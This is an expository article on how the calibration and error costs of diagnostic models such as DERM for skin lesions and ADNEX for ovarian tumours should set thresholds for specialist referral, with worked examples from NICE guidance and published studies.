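# Calibration and decision costs in medical diagnosis: when a model's confidence should drive referral to a specialist

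## Diagnostic scores, referral and the two kinds of error

A diagnostic model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, a blood test or a photograph of a mole, to estimate how likely they are to have a disease. One of its main uses is to help decide who should see a specialist. Specialists are scarce, and most people who see one for a suspected cancer turn out not to have it, so a score that could safely spare some of them the referral would be useful. Any such score will sometimes be wrong, and its errors cause very different kinds of harm. Some patients with the disease go home untreated, while others without it go through unnecessary appointments, biopsies and weeks of worry.

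In England, for example, a general practitioner (GP) who looks at a mole and cannot rule out skin cancer makes an urgent referral. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which technologies to use, and its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes what happens next in a hospital that uses DERM, a program from Skin Analytics. A nurse, healthcare assistant or photographer takes pictures of the mole with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM sorts the lesion into one of seven classes, from melanoma to benign, and returns the more serious class if the picture fits more than one. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with the result and advice on what to watch for. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely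 and decides on a plan, which may mean a visit, a biopsy or treatment.

NICE allowed this use for three years while hospitals gather evidence, on condition that a health professional also checks the result for people with black or brown skin, on whom there is little data. NICE reviewed the recommendations in March 2026 and left them unchanged. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, by October 2026 DERM was live in 18 NHS trusts in the south-east and was discharging patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. A screening programme differs mainly at the start, because it invites people who have no complaint, but the step after that is much the same.

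### The error table

Only 6% of urgent skin referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer, by NICE's figures. That share is the prevalence, the proportion of a group that has the disease. For DERM's performance there is a trial at a London hospital trust by Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, with Skin Analytics staff among the authors. At the settings then in live use, the software flagged 94.0% of the cancers and cleared 73.3% of the lesions that were not cancer. The table applies those rates to 1,000 urgent referrals with one lesion each. (It simplifies a little. Only a cancer label counts as a flag here, whereas in the real service pre-cancer labels go to a dermatologist too.)

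| | Skin cancer | No skin cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 56 (true positives) | 251 (false positives) | 307 |
| Model clears the patient | 4 (false negatives) | 689 (true negatives) | 693 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a patient without the disease whom the model flags, and a false negative is a patient with the disease whom it clears. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags (here 56 of 60), and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears (689 of 940). Both group patients by whether they have the disease, which the clinic doesn't yet know, whereas predictive values group them by the model's output, which the clinic has. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease (56 of 307, or 18%), and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who don't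 (689 of 693, or 99.4%).

The software detects 94% of cancers, but more than four in five of the patients it flags have no cancer, mostly because only 6% of the group has the disease. In the trial, 67 of 789 lesions (8.5%) were malignant, and the positive predictive value was 24.6%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that value falls to 18% at 6% prevalence.

Plain accuracy is a poor guide to referral. The model classifies 745 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a rule that discharged everybody would be right for 940 of them and miss every cancer. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally serious, which they rarely are in medicine, and Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) criticize it for this in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

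The numbers in the table are also less certain than they look. The trial included only 67 cancers, so the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 84.7% to 98.1%, which means between one and nine missed cancers per 1,000 patients. The kind of cancer also matters. The software flagged all eight melanomas at these settings, and the lesions it missed were all basal cell carcinomas, which NICE does not count among the high-risk skin cancers. NICE also notes that the company's economic model assumed a specificity of just 42%, based on real-world data. That would put 545 people in the false-positive cell.

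A label such as "benign" usually comes from comparing a score with a cut-off that someone chose. Marsden and colleagues also ran the same software at stricter settings, with 91.0% sensitivity and 83.2% specificity. Per 1,000 patients, those settings would give 158 false positives instead of 251, but would miss roughly two more cancers. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) argues that no model has a single sensitivity, because sensitivity depends on the cut-off. The data cannot determine whether finding two more cancers is worth 93 extra referrals; the right cut-off depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary referral.

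### Three things called confidence

People use "confidence" to mean at least three different quantities, and a referral rule based on the wrong one can send home patients who should see a specialist.

A model's disease probability is its estimate of the chance that the patient has the disease, and its answer confidence is its estimate of the chance that its answer is right. For a yes-or-no question, each number determines the other once the answer is known. If the disease probability is 2%, the model answers "no disease" with 98% confidence. The two numbers carry the same information, but "98% confident" sounds like a reason to stop investigating, while "a 2% chance of melanoma" may well be a reason to continue.

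Hartman, Trepanowski and colleagues (2023), in *Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study*, tested a handheld device that shines pulses of light into a mole and returns either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". The manufacturer funded the study, and every mole in it already looked suspicious to a dermatologist. With other cancers and severely abnormal moles excluded, 108 lesions received a "Monitor" result. Biopsy showed that 106 of them were benign and two were melanomas, a negative predictive value of 98.1%. Hartman and colleagues therefore still advise a biopsy when clinical suspicion is strong enough, whatever the device shows.

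NICE's guideline on suspected cancer generally uses a positive predictive value of 3% as the threshold at which symptoms justify an urgent referral, with some exceptions. A patient with a 4% chance of cancer is above that threshold, even though a model could correctly report 96% confidence that the same patient has no cancer. A patient at 2% is just below it, but Wynants and colleagues suggest that for ovarian cancer, a risk-averse person might reasonably want to act at 1%. Both thresholds are far below 50%, the point at which the model's more likely answer changes from no cancer to cancer.

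A rule that refers only the cases a model is unsure about fails at both low and high disease probabilities. Answer confidence is lowest when the probability of disease is 50% and rises in both directions from there. If a patient's probability of disease rises from 2% to 10%, the risk has increased fivefold, but answer confidence has fallen only from 98% to 90%. A patient with a 98% probability of cancer has the same answer confidence as a patient with a 2% probability. DERM avoids part of this problem by returning the more serious of two possible labels. A cancer label that is wrong four times in five is a very poor answer, but an 18% chance of cancer is enough reason for a dermatologist to examine the patient.

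The remaining quantity is uncertainty about the estimate itself. The same disease probability of 10% may come from a model trained on thousands of similar patients, or it may be an accident of how the model was built. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much this matters for women with an ovarian tumour, where the score would guide referral to a specialist cancer surgeon. They set aside 100 real patients and trained 59,400 models to score them. The models differed in their type, the definition of tumour size, the treatment of missing values, the hospital that supplied the data, and the random sample of patients, all of which a reasonable researcher might vary.

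The models performed well across the whole group but often gave very different estimates for the same patient. Even with 10,000 patients in each training set, the range that held the middle 95% of a patient's estimates was on average 39 percentage points wide, and for one patient it was 99 points wide. With a cut-off of 10%, an average of 11% of the models would have led to the opposite decision from the majority for a given patient, barely less than the 12% with training sets of 400. When only the random sample varied, the 95% range shrank from 22 points with 400 patients to 4 points with 10,000. An ordinary confidence interval captures only this sampling variation, so a narrow interval around a risk estimate can leave out most of the uncertainty.

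How to act on this uncertainty is less obvious. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk were 5% or more. The fitted formula puts his risk at 5.1%, but averaging over all the risks that are plausible given the data puts it at 4.7%, so he would no longer choose the biopsy. Such changes happen mainly to people whose risk was already close to their threshold. More often, a wide uncertainty interval is a reason to get another test or another opinion before acting. It is a different signal from a high probability of disease and can't be used in place of one.

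### Ranking patients and getting the probabilities right

Everything above assumes that the predicted probability of disease is reliable. That depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients given a risk of 10% have the disease. Discrimination is a separate property, which is how well a score ranks patients with the disease above patients without it. The usual summary is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

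A model can rank patients well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Halving every probability a model gives leaves its AUC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order. But a patient whose estimated risk was 4% now has an estimate of 2%, which is below NICE's referral threshold.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In data on two million British patients, NICE Framingham ranked people marginally better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. QRISK2's probabilities were about right. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing between the models on AUC alone would therefore nearly double the number of men selected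 for treatment.

The opposite failure is to give every patient the average risk, which Flores and colleagues, borrowing a term from weather forecasting, call the climatological forecast. A model that gave each of the 1,000 skin patients in the table a 6% risk of cancer would be perfectly calibrated, since 6% of them have it, but its AUC would be 0.5. It would refer all 1,000 patients with a cut-off of 3% and none with a cut-off of 10%.

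Well-calibrated models can still disagree about an individual patient, because calibration is measured across groups. Barreñada and colleagues point out that two models can be equally useful across a population while one recommends treating a particular patient and the other does not.

### What an unneeded referral costs

For one patient, a false positive is often a minor harm compared with a missed cancer, but false positives affect many more people. Breast screening in England recalls about 4% of women for further tests, and about 77% of those recalled, some 65,000 women a year, do not have cancer, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*.

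Many women who get a false positive on a mammogram are badly frightened for a while. *Psychosocial consequences among women with false-positive results after mammography screening in Norway* cites several reviews that found more distress in the first three months. Studies disagree about whether the distress lasts. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* suggests, plausibly, that they disagree because they used different questionnaires. The European studies that found long-term effects used one written for breast screening, while an American study that found only a passing rise in anxiety used six general questions. Outside breast screening, *The half-painted picture* describes a lung study of 2,812 people in which a false positive made no significant difference to anxiety or quality of life after one month or six. A general questionnaire could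 easily miss a fear that returns only with the next mammogram, so the null results don't rule out lasting distress.

False alarms may also discourage people from returning for screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports an analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women returned after a true-negative result, 67% after a false positive that led to advice to have a biopsy, and 61% after one that led to an early repeat scan. In other data from the same review, the drop was only about 3%.

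The physical harm from a false positive depends almost entirely on what the specialist does next. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* estimates that lung and breast screening would each produce about 3.3 million false positives a year in the United States. The lung results would lead to 260,000 invasive procedures and about 1,000 complications, while the breast results would lead to 33,000 biopsies and about 500 complications. Surgery is riskier still, and Wynants and colleagues assume a 5% risk of severe complications from operating on an ovarian tumour that proves benign.

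Money and time are easier to count. Marsden and colleagues estimate that a face-to-face dermatology visit costs £163.41 and takes 15 minutes of a specialist's time, and that a biopsy costs £257.43 and takes about half an hour. If each of the 251 false positives in the table led to one visit and nothing else, the visits would cost about £41,000 and take about 63 hours of specialists' time.

NICE counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the English NHS, 159 full-time vacancies and a backlog of 441,000 appointments. Urgent cancer referrals take up dermatologists' hours and so delay appointments for people with painful inflammatory skin disease. They can also delay appointments for people with cancer, because about a quarter of melanomas are found among the non-urgent referrals, according to figures that Marsden and colleagues cite.

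## Setting the referral threshold from the costs of errors

Lowering the cut-off for referral finds more disease but also sends more healthy people to a specialist. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to choose a cut-off for treatment. They considered a doctor who suspects a disease, can't test any further, and has a drug or operation that helps people with the disease and harms people without it. The same argument gives a referral threshold if the doctor is deciding whether to refer the patient instead of whether to treat.

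### Deriving the threshold

A decision about referral can end in any of the four cells of the error table, and each cell has a cost. The unit can be deaths, pounds or anything else, provided it is the same for all four. Suppose a patient's disease probability is *p*. Over many patients with that probability, the average costs of the two choices are:

- Refer: *p* × (cost of a true positive) + (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false positive)
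- Don't refer: *p* × (cost of a false negative) + (1 − *p*) × (cost of a true negative)

If the patient has the disease, referral replaces the cost of a false negative with the lower cost of a true positive. The difference is the benefit of referral, *B*. If the patient doesn't have the disease, referral replaces the cost of a true negative with the higher cost of a false positive, and that difference is the harm, *H*. Referring is therefore cheaper on average when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *H*. At the referral threshold, *t*, the two are equal:

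*t* × *B* = (1 − *t*) × *H*, which gives *t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter on the method, notes that the threshold is 50% only when benefit and harm are equal, and that it may be below 10% for a safe and effective treatment, such as antibiotics for pneumonia. The same formula also gives the ratio implied by a threshold. The chapter describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye that the definitive scan requires. Many physicians say they would start blood thinners if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%, which implies that they judge the benefit to be 9 to 19 times the harm.

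Prevalence does not appear in the formula, so a disease's rarity doesn't change the probability threshold, although fewer patients will reach it. But a threshold on a raw measurement, such as the level of a protein in the blood, has to change with prevalence, because the same level means a higher probability of disease where the disease is more common. The formula also assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated. Poor calibration will put patients on the wrong side of a correctly chosen threshold.

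Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999), in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the other assumptions of the 1975 model: the patient either has one disease or doesn't have it, and an effective, well-defined treatment exists. Referral fits these assumptions less well than treatment does, because a patient who isn't referred today may be referred next month. The benefit of referring the patient now is then a diagnosis one month earlier, which can be worth much less than a cure.

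The formula can also count the same harm twice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient who has had one blood clot and may have another. The second clot is both the "disease" and the outcome treatment is meant to prevent, so its probability and its harm are no longer separate quantities. The paper suggests assuming the underlying condition is present and asking how high the risk of another clot must be before treatment is worthwhile. This problem mostly doesn't arise with suspected cancer, because a pathologist can establish whether a tumour is malignant before the patient's outcome is known.

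### Two thresholds when a test is available

Often the doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It replaces the single threshold with two, and a test is useful only when the probability of disease falls between them. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely to treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave the disease likely enough to treat.

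At the sensitivity and specificity that Marsden and colleagues measured, for example, a flag from the skin cancer software DERM multiplies the odds of cancer by about 3.5, and a clear result divides them by about 12. If the referral threshold is NICE's 3% and we ignore any cost of using the software, its result can change the decision only for patients whose probability of cancer beforehand is between about 0.9% and 27%. If a GP already puts the chance at 40%, a clear result would lower it to about 5%, which is still above the threshold, so the GP should refer the patient anyway. If the chance is 0.5%, a flag would raise it only to 1.7%, which is still below the threshold.

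The average urgent skin referral, at 6%, is well inside the range. Any cost or risk of the test narrows the range from both ends, so a specialist's review, which is an expensive test, makes sense for fewer patients than a cheap photograph does. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity is the same at every starting probability. According to the textbook chapter, this can be false because early disease, when the probability is low, may be harder to detect.

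### The costs of a missed ovarian cancer

Wynants and colleagues apply the single-threshold formula to ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The model uses the woman's age, her blood level of the protein CA125, several features of the ultrasound scan, and whether she is at a specialist cancer centre.

They measure cost as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe harm. For a missed cancer they estimate 95, because treatment comes late and a general surgeon or gynaecologist operates instead of a specialist cancer team. For a detected cancer they estimate 15, because some women do badly despite early detection and treatment has its own risks. The cost of operating on a benign tumour is 5, for complications such as blood clots and bowel injuries. The cost of correctly leaving a benign tumour alone is 0, because the woman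 has only had an ultrasound.

The benefit of acting on a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the harm of acting on a benign tumour is 5. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

The table gives the sensitivity and specificity that Wynants and colleagues report at three cut-offs, in data where 41% of the tumours were malignant. The other columns show what those rates and costs would mean for 1,000 women.

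| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | Unneeded operations | Deaths or severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 98 | 59 | 143 |

The 31% cut-off produces the fewest errors, 138 compared with 238 at 6%, but 25 more women die or are severely harmed than at 6%. Operating on all 1,000 women would harm 91, so if errors are weighted this way, using ADNEX at its most accurate cut-off is worse than operating on everyone.

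A 50% cut-off would be right only if an unneeded operation did as much harm as detecting a cancer does good. With the benefit of detection set at 80, equal harm would mean that 80% of women with benign tumours died or suffered severe harm from surgery. Wynants and colleagues estimate 5%. Choosing the cut-off with the fewest errors also treats the two errors as equally harmful. The two cut-offs would coincide for a perfectly calibrated model, but they differ here because ADNEX's estimates between 31% and 50% were too low. By the table's figures, roughly 60% of the women with estimates in that range had cancer.

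The error costs are rough estimates, but the result doesn't depend much on their exact values. A cut-off of 10% again gives a total of about 80 deaths or severe harms. The serious losses occur at cut-offs of 31% or 50%, which nobody would choose after considering the costs.

### Asking people for the ratio

For most referral decisions nobody has estimates like these, so it is easier to ask for the ratio directly. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (2016) suggests asking doctors for the maximum number of patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer. Wynants and colleagues ask instead how many unneeded operations one detected cancer is worth. If the answer is 16, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 16), which is 6% again. The two questions give slightly different thresholds because the first counts the patient who has cancer and the second doesn't.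 Ten biopsies to find one cancer means a threshold of 10%, while ten unneeded biopsies per cancer found means 9%.

The threshold is the lowest risk at which a patient is worth referring, and most of those referred will be well above it. At ADNEX's 6% cut-off, 64% of the women it flags have cancer. A surgeon who thinks of the average woman in that group would say that fewer than one operation is wasted for each cancer found, and would set the threshold far too high.

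In more formal methods, people say how much of one outcome they would trade for another. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a man with chronic pancreatitis whose internists wanted an operation and whose surgeons didn't. He could expect to live 20 years, and he said that 20 years in pain were worth 12 years without it. The operation relieved pain in about 60% of patients and killed 5%. The chapter gives an expected 16.8 healthy years with surgery and 12 without, and this persuaded the surgeons to operate. The 16.8 seems to leave out the operative deaths. Including them gives 16.0, which still favors surgery.

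### Whose costs count

The man with pancreatitis supplied the values himself. In practice doctors often supply them, but Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' judgements tend to differ from patients' views, "which ultimately matter more". Djulbegovic and colleagues account for patients' views with a weight that expresses how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. The threshold rises in proportion to this weight. A woman who minds surgical complications twice as much as is assumed in the ADNEX example would have a threshold of about 12% instead of 6%.

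Referrals also affect other patients. Wynants and colleagues point out that a false positive may deserve more weight where waiting lists for specialists are long. Suppose each referral in the ovarian example does 5 units of harm to the women further back in the queue. The harm of an unneeded referral rises to 10, and the benefit of a needed one falls to 75 because it also takes up an appointment. The threshold becomes 10 / 85, or 12%. A longer queue can therefore justify a higher threshold even though a missed cancer is just as bad for the woman who has it.

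Including money is harder because someone must then decide how much a year of healthy life is worth, a decision that a national health service can hardly avoid. Gouvernet and colleagues observe that clinicians are always reluctant to let cost influence treatment, and that people accept this kind of calculation more readily for populations than for individuals.

### England's 3% threshold

A committee set England's 3% threshold for suspected cancer referrals in NICE's 2015 guideline. The previous guideline had used a wide range of risks, few of them below 5%. According to NICE, the committee wanted a lower figure to improve diagnosis, considered the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of referring more people, and settled on a positive predictive value of 3%. If applied to an individual, this threshold would mean that the benefit of referring someone with cancer is about 32 times the harm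 of referring someone without it.

NICE still uses the 3% figure. Its guideline *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026) now has an age limit for unexplained weight loss because the predictive value reaches 3% in people aged 60 and over. According to NICE's *Update information*, people whose symptoms indicate at least a 3% chance of oesophageal or stomach cancer became eligible for a suspected-cancer referral in May 2025. The guideline had previously sent them directly for an endoscopy.

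A positive predictive value is an average, so it can be high even when some of the patients it covers have a low risk. NICE's evidence review for the 2026 update, *Suspected cancer* (2026), includes CA125 results for more than 40,000 women aged 70 to 79 with possible symptoms of ovarian cancer. Among those with a level of 22 or more, 7.6% had cancer, well above the 3% threshold. But most of those cancers were in women with much higher levels. The review's sensitivities and specificities imply a risk of just under 1% for women with levels between 22 and 35, the group that a lower cut-off would add.

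Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* also complained that the 2015 guideline panel had given no cogent argument for basing a 3% threshold on simple combinations of symptoms when a more sophisticated risk assessment was possible. The complaint has some force, because a list of symptoms gives a man with several risk factors the same 3% risk as a man with none. The British Gynaecological Cancer Society raised a similar objection during the 2026 update. In the consultation responses, NICE's *Suspected Cancer* (2026), it urged NICE to consider a study of about 2,400 patients that had found ADNEX the most accurate test for ovarian cancer. NICE replied that the update covered primary care and ADNEX is mainly a hospital tool, but that it might revise its separate guidance for hospitals.

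The 2026 update also shows a committee using costs to set a threshold, in this case the CA125 level at which a woman should have an urgent ultrasound scan. The old threshold was 35 at any age. In an economic model, lower cut-offs for women of 50 and over, equivalent to a cancer risk of about 1%, would have cost £25,712 for each quality-adjusted life-year gained (a year of life in full health, or its equivalent). That is above the £20,000 that NICE uses as its lower limit. These cut-offs would also have needed £5.9 million a year from services that were already short of capacity. The committee instead chose cut-offs that match a risk of 1.4%, at £12,593 per quality-adjusted life-year and about £2.45 million a year. The cut-off is now 31 for women in their fifties and 24 for women in their sixties, because the same CA125 level means a higher risk in the older group.

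In the economic model, age-based cut-offs for women under 50 would save £35,348 for each life-year lost. By NICE's usual standard that is worth accepting, because the money could buy more health elsewhere. The committee rejected the change because it would miss cancers, which it "considered unacceptable", and kept the cut-off at 35 for women aged 40 to 49. So it declined to spend £25,712 to gain a year of healthy life in one age group and also declined to save £35,348 by giving one up in another. A single exchange rate between money and health can't produce both decisions. The committee had other concerns, including late diagnosis in younger women and the poor accuracy of the new cut-offs, but it also seems to have regarded taking away a chance of detection as worse than failing to add one, a distinction the threshold formula doesn't include.

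### Net benefit and the decision curve

The ratio *H* / *B*, which sets the threshold *t*, can also be used to measure how useful a model is. This measure, called net benefit, is the share of patients who are true positives minus *t* / (1 − *t*) times the share who are false positives. The multiplier *t* / (1 − *t*) is the odds of the threshold and equals *H* / *B*, so it converts false positives into the same unit as true positives.

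At the 6% threshold in the ovarian example, the odds are 5/80, or 1/16, so 16 unneeded operations offset the benefit of one detected cancer. ADNEX finds 402 cancers per 1,000 women and leads to 230 unneeded operations, so its net benefit is 0.402 − 0.230/16, or about 0.388. Operating on everyone finds all 410 cancers but leads to 590 unneeded operations, for a net benefit of about 0.373. Operating on nobody has a net benefit of zero. The advantage of ADNEX over operating on everyone is roughly 0.015, equivalent to finding 15 more cancers per 1,000 women with no more unneeded operations. This advantage is small, even though ADNEX discriminates well, because operating on everyone also has a high net benefit when missing a cancer is 16 times as bad as an unneeded operation.

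A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the results, with the two policies that need no model for comparison. These are some points on the curve for ADNEX, worked out from the sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues report:

| Threshold | Net benefit of ADNEX | Net benefit of operating on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
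| 20% | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.18 |

Each row uses its threshold both as the model's cut-off and to set the relative weight of the two errors. If the cut-off and the weight don't match, a good model can look useless. At a cut-off of 31%, with unneeded operations still weighted at 1/16, the net benefit of ADNEX falls to about 0.355, below that of operating on everyone. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC can't show this, because none of them accounts for how harmful each error is.

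### When nobody knows the costs

An obvious objection is that the costs are guesses. Wynants and colleagues concede that reliable figures are rarely available and may not apply in another country or decade. Gouvernet and colleagues add that people understand probabilities poorly and struggle to put numbers on outcomes. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors haven't widely used the threshold model, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly different from the ones they act on.

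In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer varied the values to see whether the decision changed. The decision curve does the same for a model. Wynants and colleagues would ask for the highest and lowest number of false positives that a reasonable person might accept to find one true positive, rather than for one correct ratio. In serious illness the upper limit for the threshold is usually 50%, because few people think an unneeded referral is worse than a missed case. If a model has the highest net benefit over the whole range, people who disagree about how bad each error is can still agree to use it. ADNEX has a higher net benefit than both simple policies at every threshold in the table, so surgeons should prefer it whether they would accept one unneeded operation per cancer or 16.

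This is a good way to decide whether to use a model, but the clinic still needs a cut-off. Lowering the ADNEX cut-off from 20% to 6% would find about 20 more cancers and cause about 112 more unneeded operations per 1,000 women. Both cut-offs are within the reasonable range, and the curve doesn't show which is better. Someone has to decide whether finding one more cancer is worth five or six unneeded operations. If nobody does, the clinic usually ends up using the cut-off that came with the software. If the curves of two models cross within the range, the choice of model also depends on how many unneeded operations are acceptable for each cancer found.

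The curve also gives every true positive the same value. In the skin cancer trial, that would make a missed basal cell carcinoma as bad as a missed melanoma. A model that finds more basal cell carcinomas and fewer melanomas could have a higher net benefit at every threshold and still be worse for patients. Weighting each cancer by the harm of missing it would fix this, but that requires more of the numbers that nobody has.

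### Giving patients the risk itself

Patients' values differ, so one option is to report the probability and let them set the threshold. Wynants and colleagues argue for this wherever there is time to discuss the decision. Any cut-off treats everyone on the same side of it alike. With a cut-off of 31%, a woman with a 30% risk of ovarian cancer is "low-risk", along with a woman at 1%. She might well decide differently if she were told that 30 of every 100 women with her result have cancer. The argument is strongest when a model discriminates only moderately, because the groups above and below any cut-off then overlap a lot. For example, models that estimate the chance of pregnancy are only moderately good at separating couples who will conceive from those who won't, but their estimates can still provide useful advice to couples who are having difficulty conceiving.

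Suspected prostate cancer is another example. Many prostate cancers grow slowly and might never shorten a man's life, and NICE accepts that some men would rather avoid invasive tests and treatment that may not help them. It sets cut-offs for the PSA blood test by age but asks doctors only to consider referral above them, taking the man's preferences and other illnesses into account. A man can better decide whether he wants a referral if he knows his risk as well as whether his result is above the cut-off.

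In an emergency department there may be no time for such a conversation, and Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups with a recommended action for each are more practical there. To make an informed choice, the patient also needs the system to report a probability that is reasonably well calibrated. DERM gives only a label, so a patient who would want a dermatologist's opinion at a 1% risk can't tell from the word "benign" whether their risk is above or below 1%.

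## Measuring calibration and the harm done by miscalibration

A referral threshold is useful only if the model's probabilities are roughly right, at least for patients near the threshold. A small error there can mean that a patient with cancer isn't referred, while a much larger error elsewhere may not change any referral. Most of the usual calibration statistics don't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

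### A small error that does harm and a large one that doesn't

The harms that Wynants and colleagues estimated for ovarian tumours give a threshold for surgery of about a 6% risk of cancer. If a model puts the risk at 4% for 1,000 women whose true risk is 8%, they fall below the threshold and nobody operates. Without surgery, 0.08 × 95 = 7.6% of them would be expected to die or suffer severe harm, compared with 0.08 × 15 + 0.92 × 5 = 5.8% with surgery. The model's error therefore leads to 18 more deaths or severe harms among the 1,000 women.

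Now suppose that another 1,000 women have a 50% risk and the model predicts 30%. This error is five times as large, but both figures are far above 6%, so the women have the operation either way and the error does no harm.

Once a score is on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss depends on the true risk, not on the score. For the women with an 8% risk, the loss would still be 1.8 if the model had estimated their risk at 0.1%. If their true risk were 30% and the model estimated it at 4%, the loss would be 20.5 per woman. Operating on women whose risk is 4% because the model estimates it at 8% also causes a loss, of 1.6 per woman.

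### The calibration plot

Researchers can't observe a single patient's true risk, so they check calibration in groups. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) did this for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, using 894 women who had surgery, 434 (49%) of whom had a malignant tumour. They divided the women into ten equal groups by predicted risk, then plotted each group's average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share who had cancer on the vertical axis. The points for a well-calibrated model lie on the diagonal. ADNEX's curve was above the diagonal almost everywhere, so women at nearly every level of predicted risk had cancer more often than the model predicted.

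A calibration plot depends on how the researcher forms the groups, and women with very different predictions can end up in the same one. If the lowest group runs from 0% to 10%, its single point doesn't show whether predictions of 6% are accurate. A smoothed curve avoids groups but needs a lot of data. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, suggest at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. If 6% of urgent skin referrals have cancer, 200 cancers would require more than 3,300 patients, and the London trial of DERM had only 67.

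Even a perfect calibration plot shows only averages across patients with similar scores. In the same paper, Van Calster and colleagues simulated a model that gave two of its four predictors too much weight and the other two too little. Its calibration curve followed the diagonal exactly because the errors cancelled out among patients with the same score, but its estimates were wrong for many combinations of characteristics. They define "strong calibration" as being right for every such combination, and they consider this unrealistic in practice.

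### Intercept and slope

Two numbers can summarise the plot. Both come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own predictions, which fits a straight line on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*)):

log-odds of disease = *a* + *b* × predicted log-odds

The calibration slope is *b*, and the calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

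A positive intercept means that the predictions are too low on average. For ADNEX it was 0.81 in the 894 women, so the odds of cancer were about 2.2 times what the model predicted. A correction of that size would raise a 4% prediction to nearly 9%, so the harmful error in the example above is realistic. The ratio of observed to expected cases, a simpler statistic, was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than the predictions added up to.

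A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model too complex for the available data learns the random noise in it. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, which is close to the ideal value of 1.

A model can have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the ideal values, and still be miscalibrated, because a bent calibration curve can have a straight line of best fit that lies on the diagonal. Ordinary logistic regression guarantees these values in the data used to build the model, so they are no evidence of good calibration there. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated patients and a model that left out a strong interaction between two predictors. The intercept and slope were perfect,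 and the error was visible only in the flexible calibration curve.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning research usually reports a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation sorts predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and measures the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

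ADNEX had an ECE of 0.091 in the 894 women, so its predictions differed from observed frequencies by about nine percentage points on average. The ECE doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low, or whether the errors were near the threshold.

Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose half the women in the lowest bin have a predicted risk of 1% and a true risk of 4%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 8% and a true risk of 5%. The average prediction and the average true risk are both 4.5%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But with a threshold of 6%, half of these women would have an operation they should not have. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) also warns that binning can miss some forms of miscalibration and that the result depends heavily on the number of bins.

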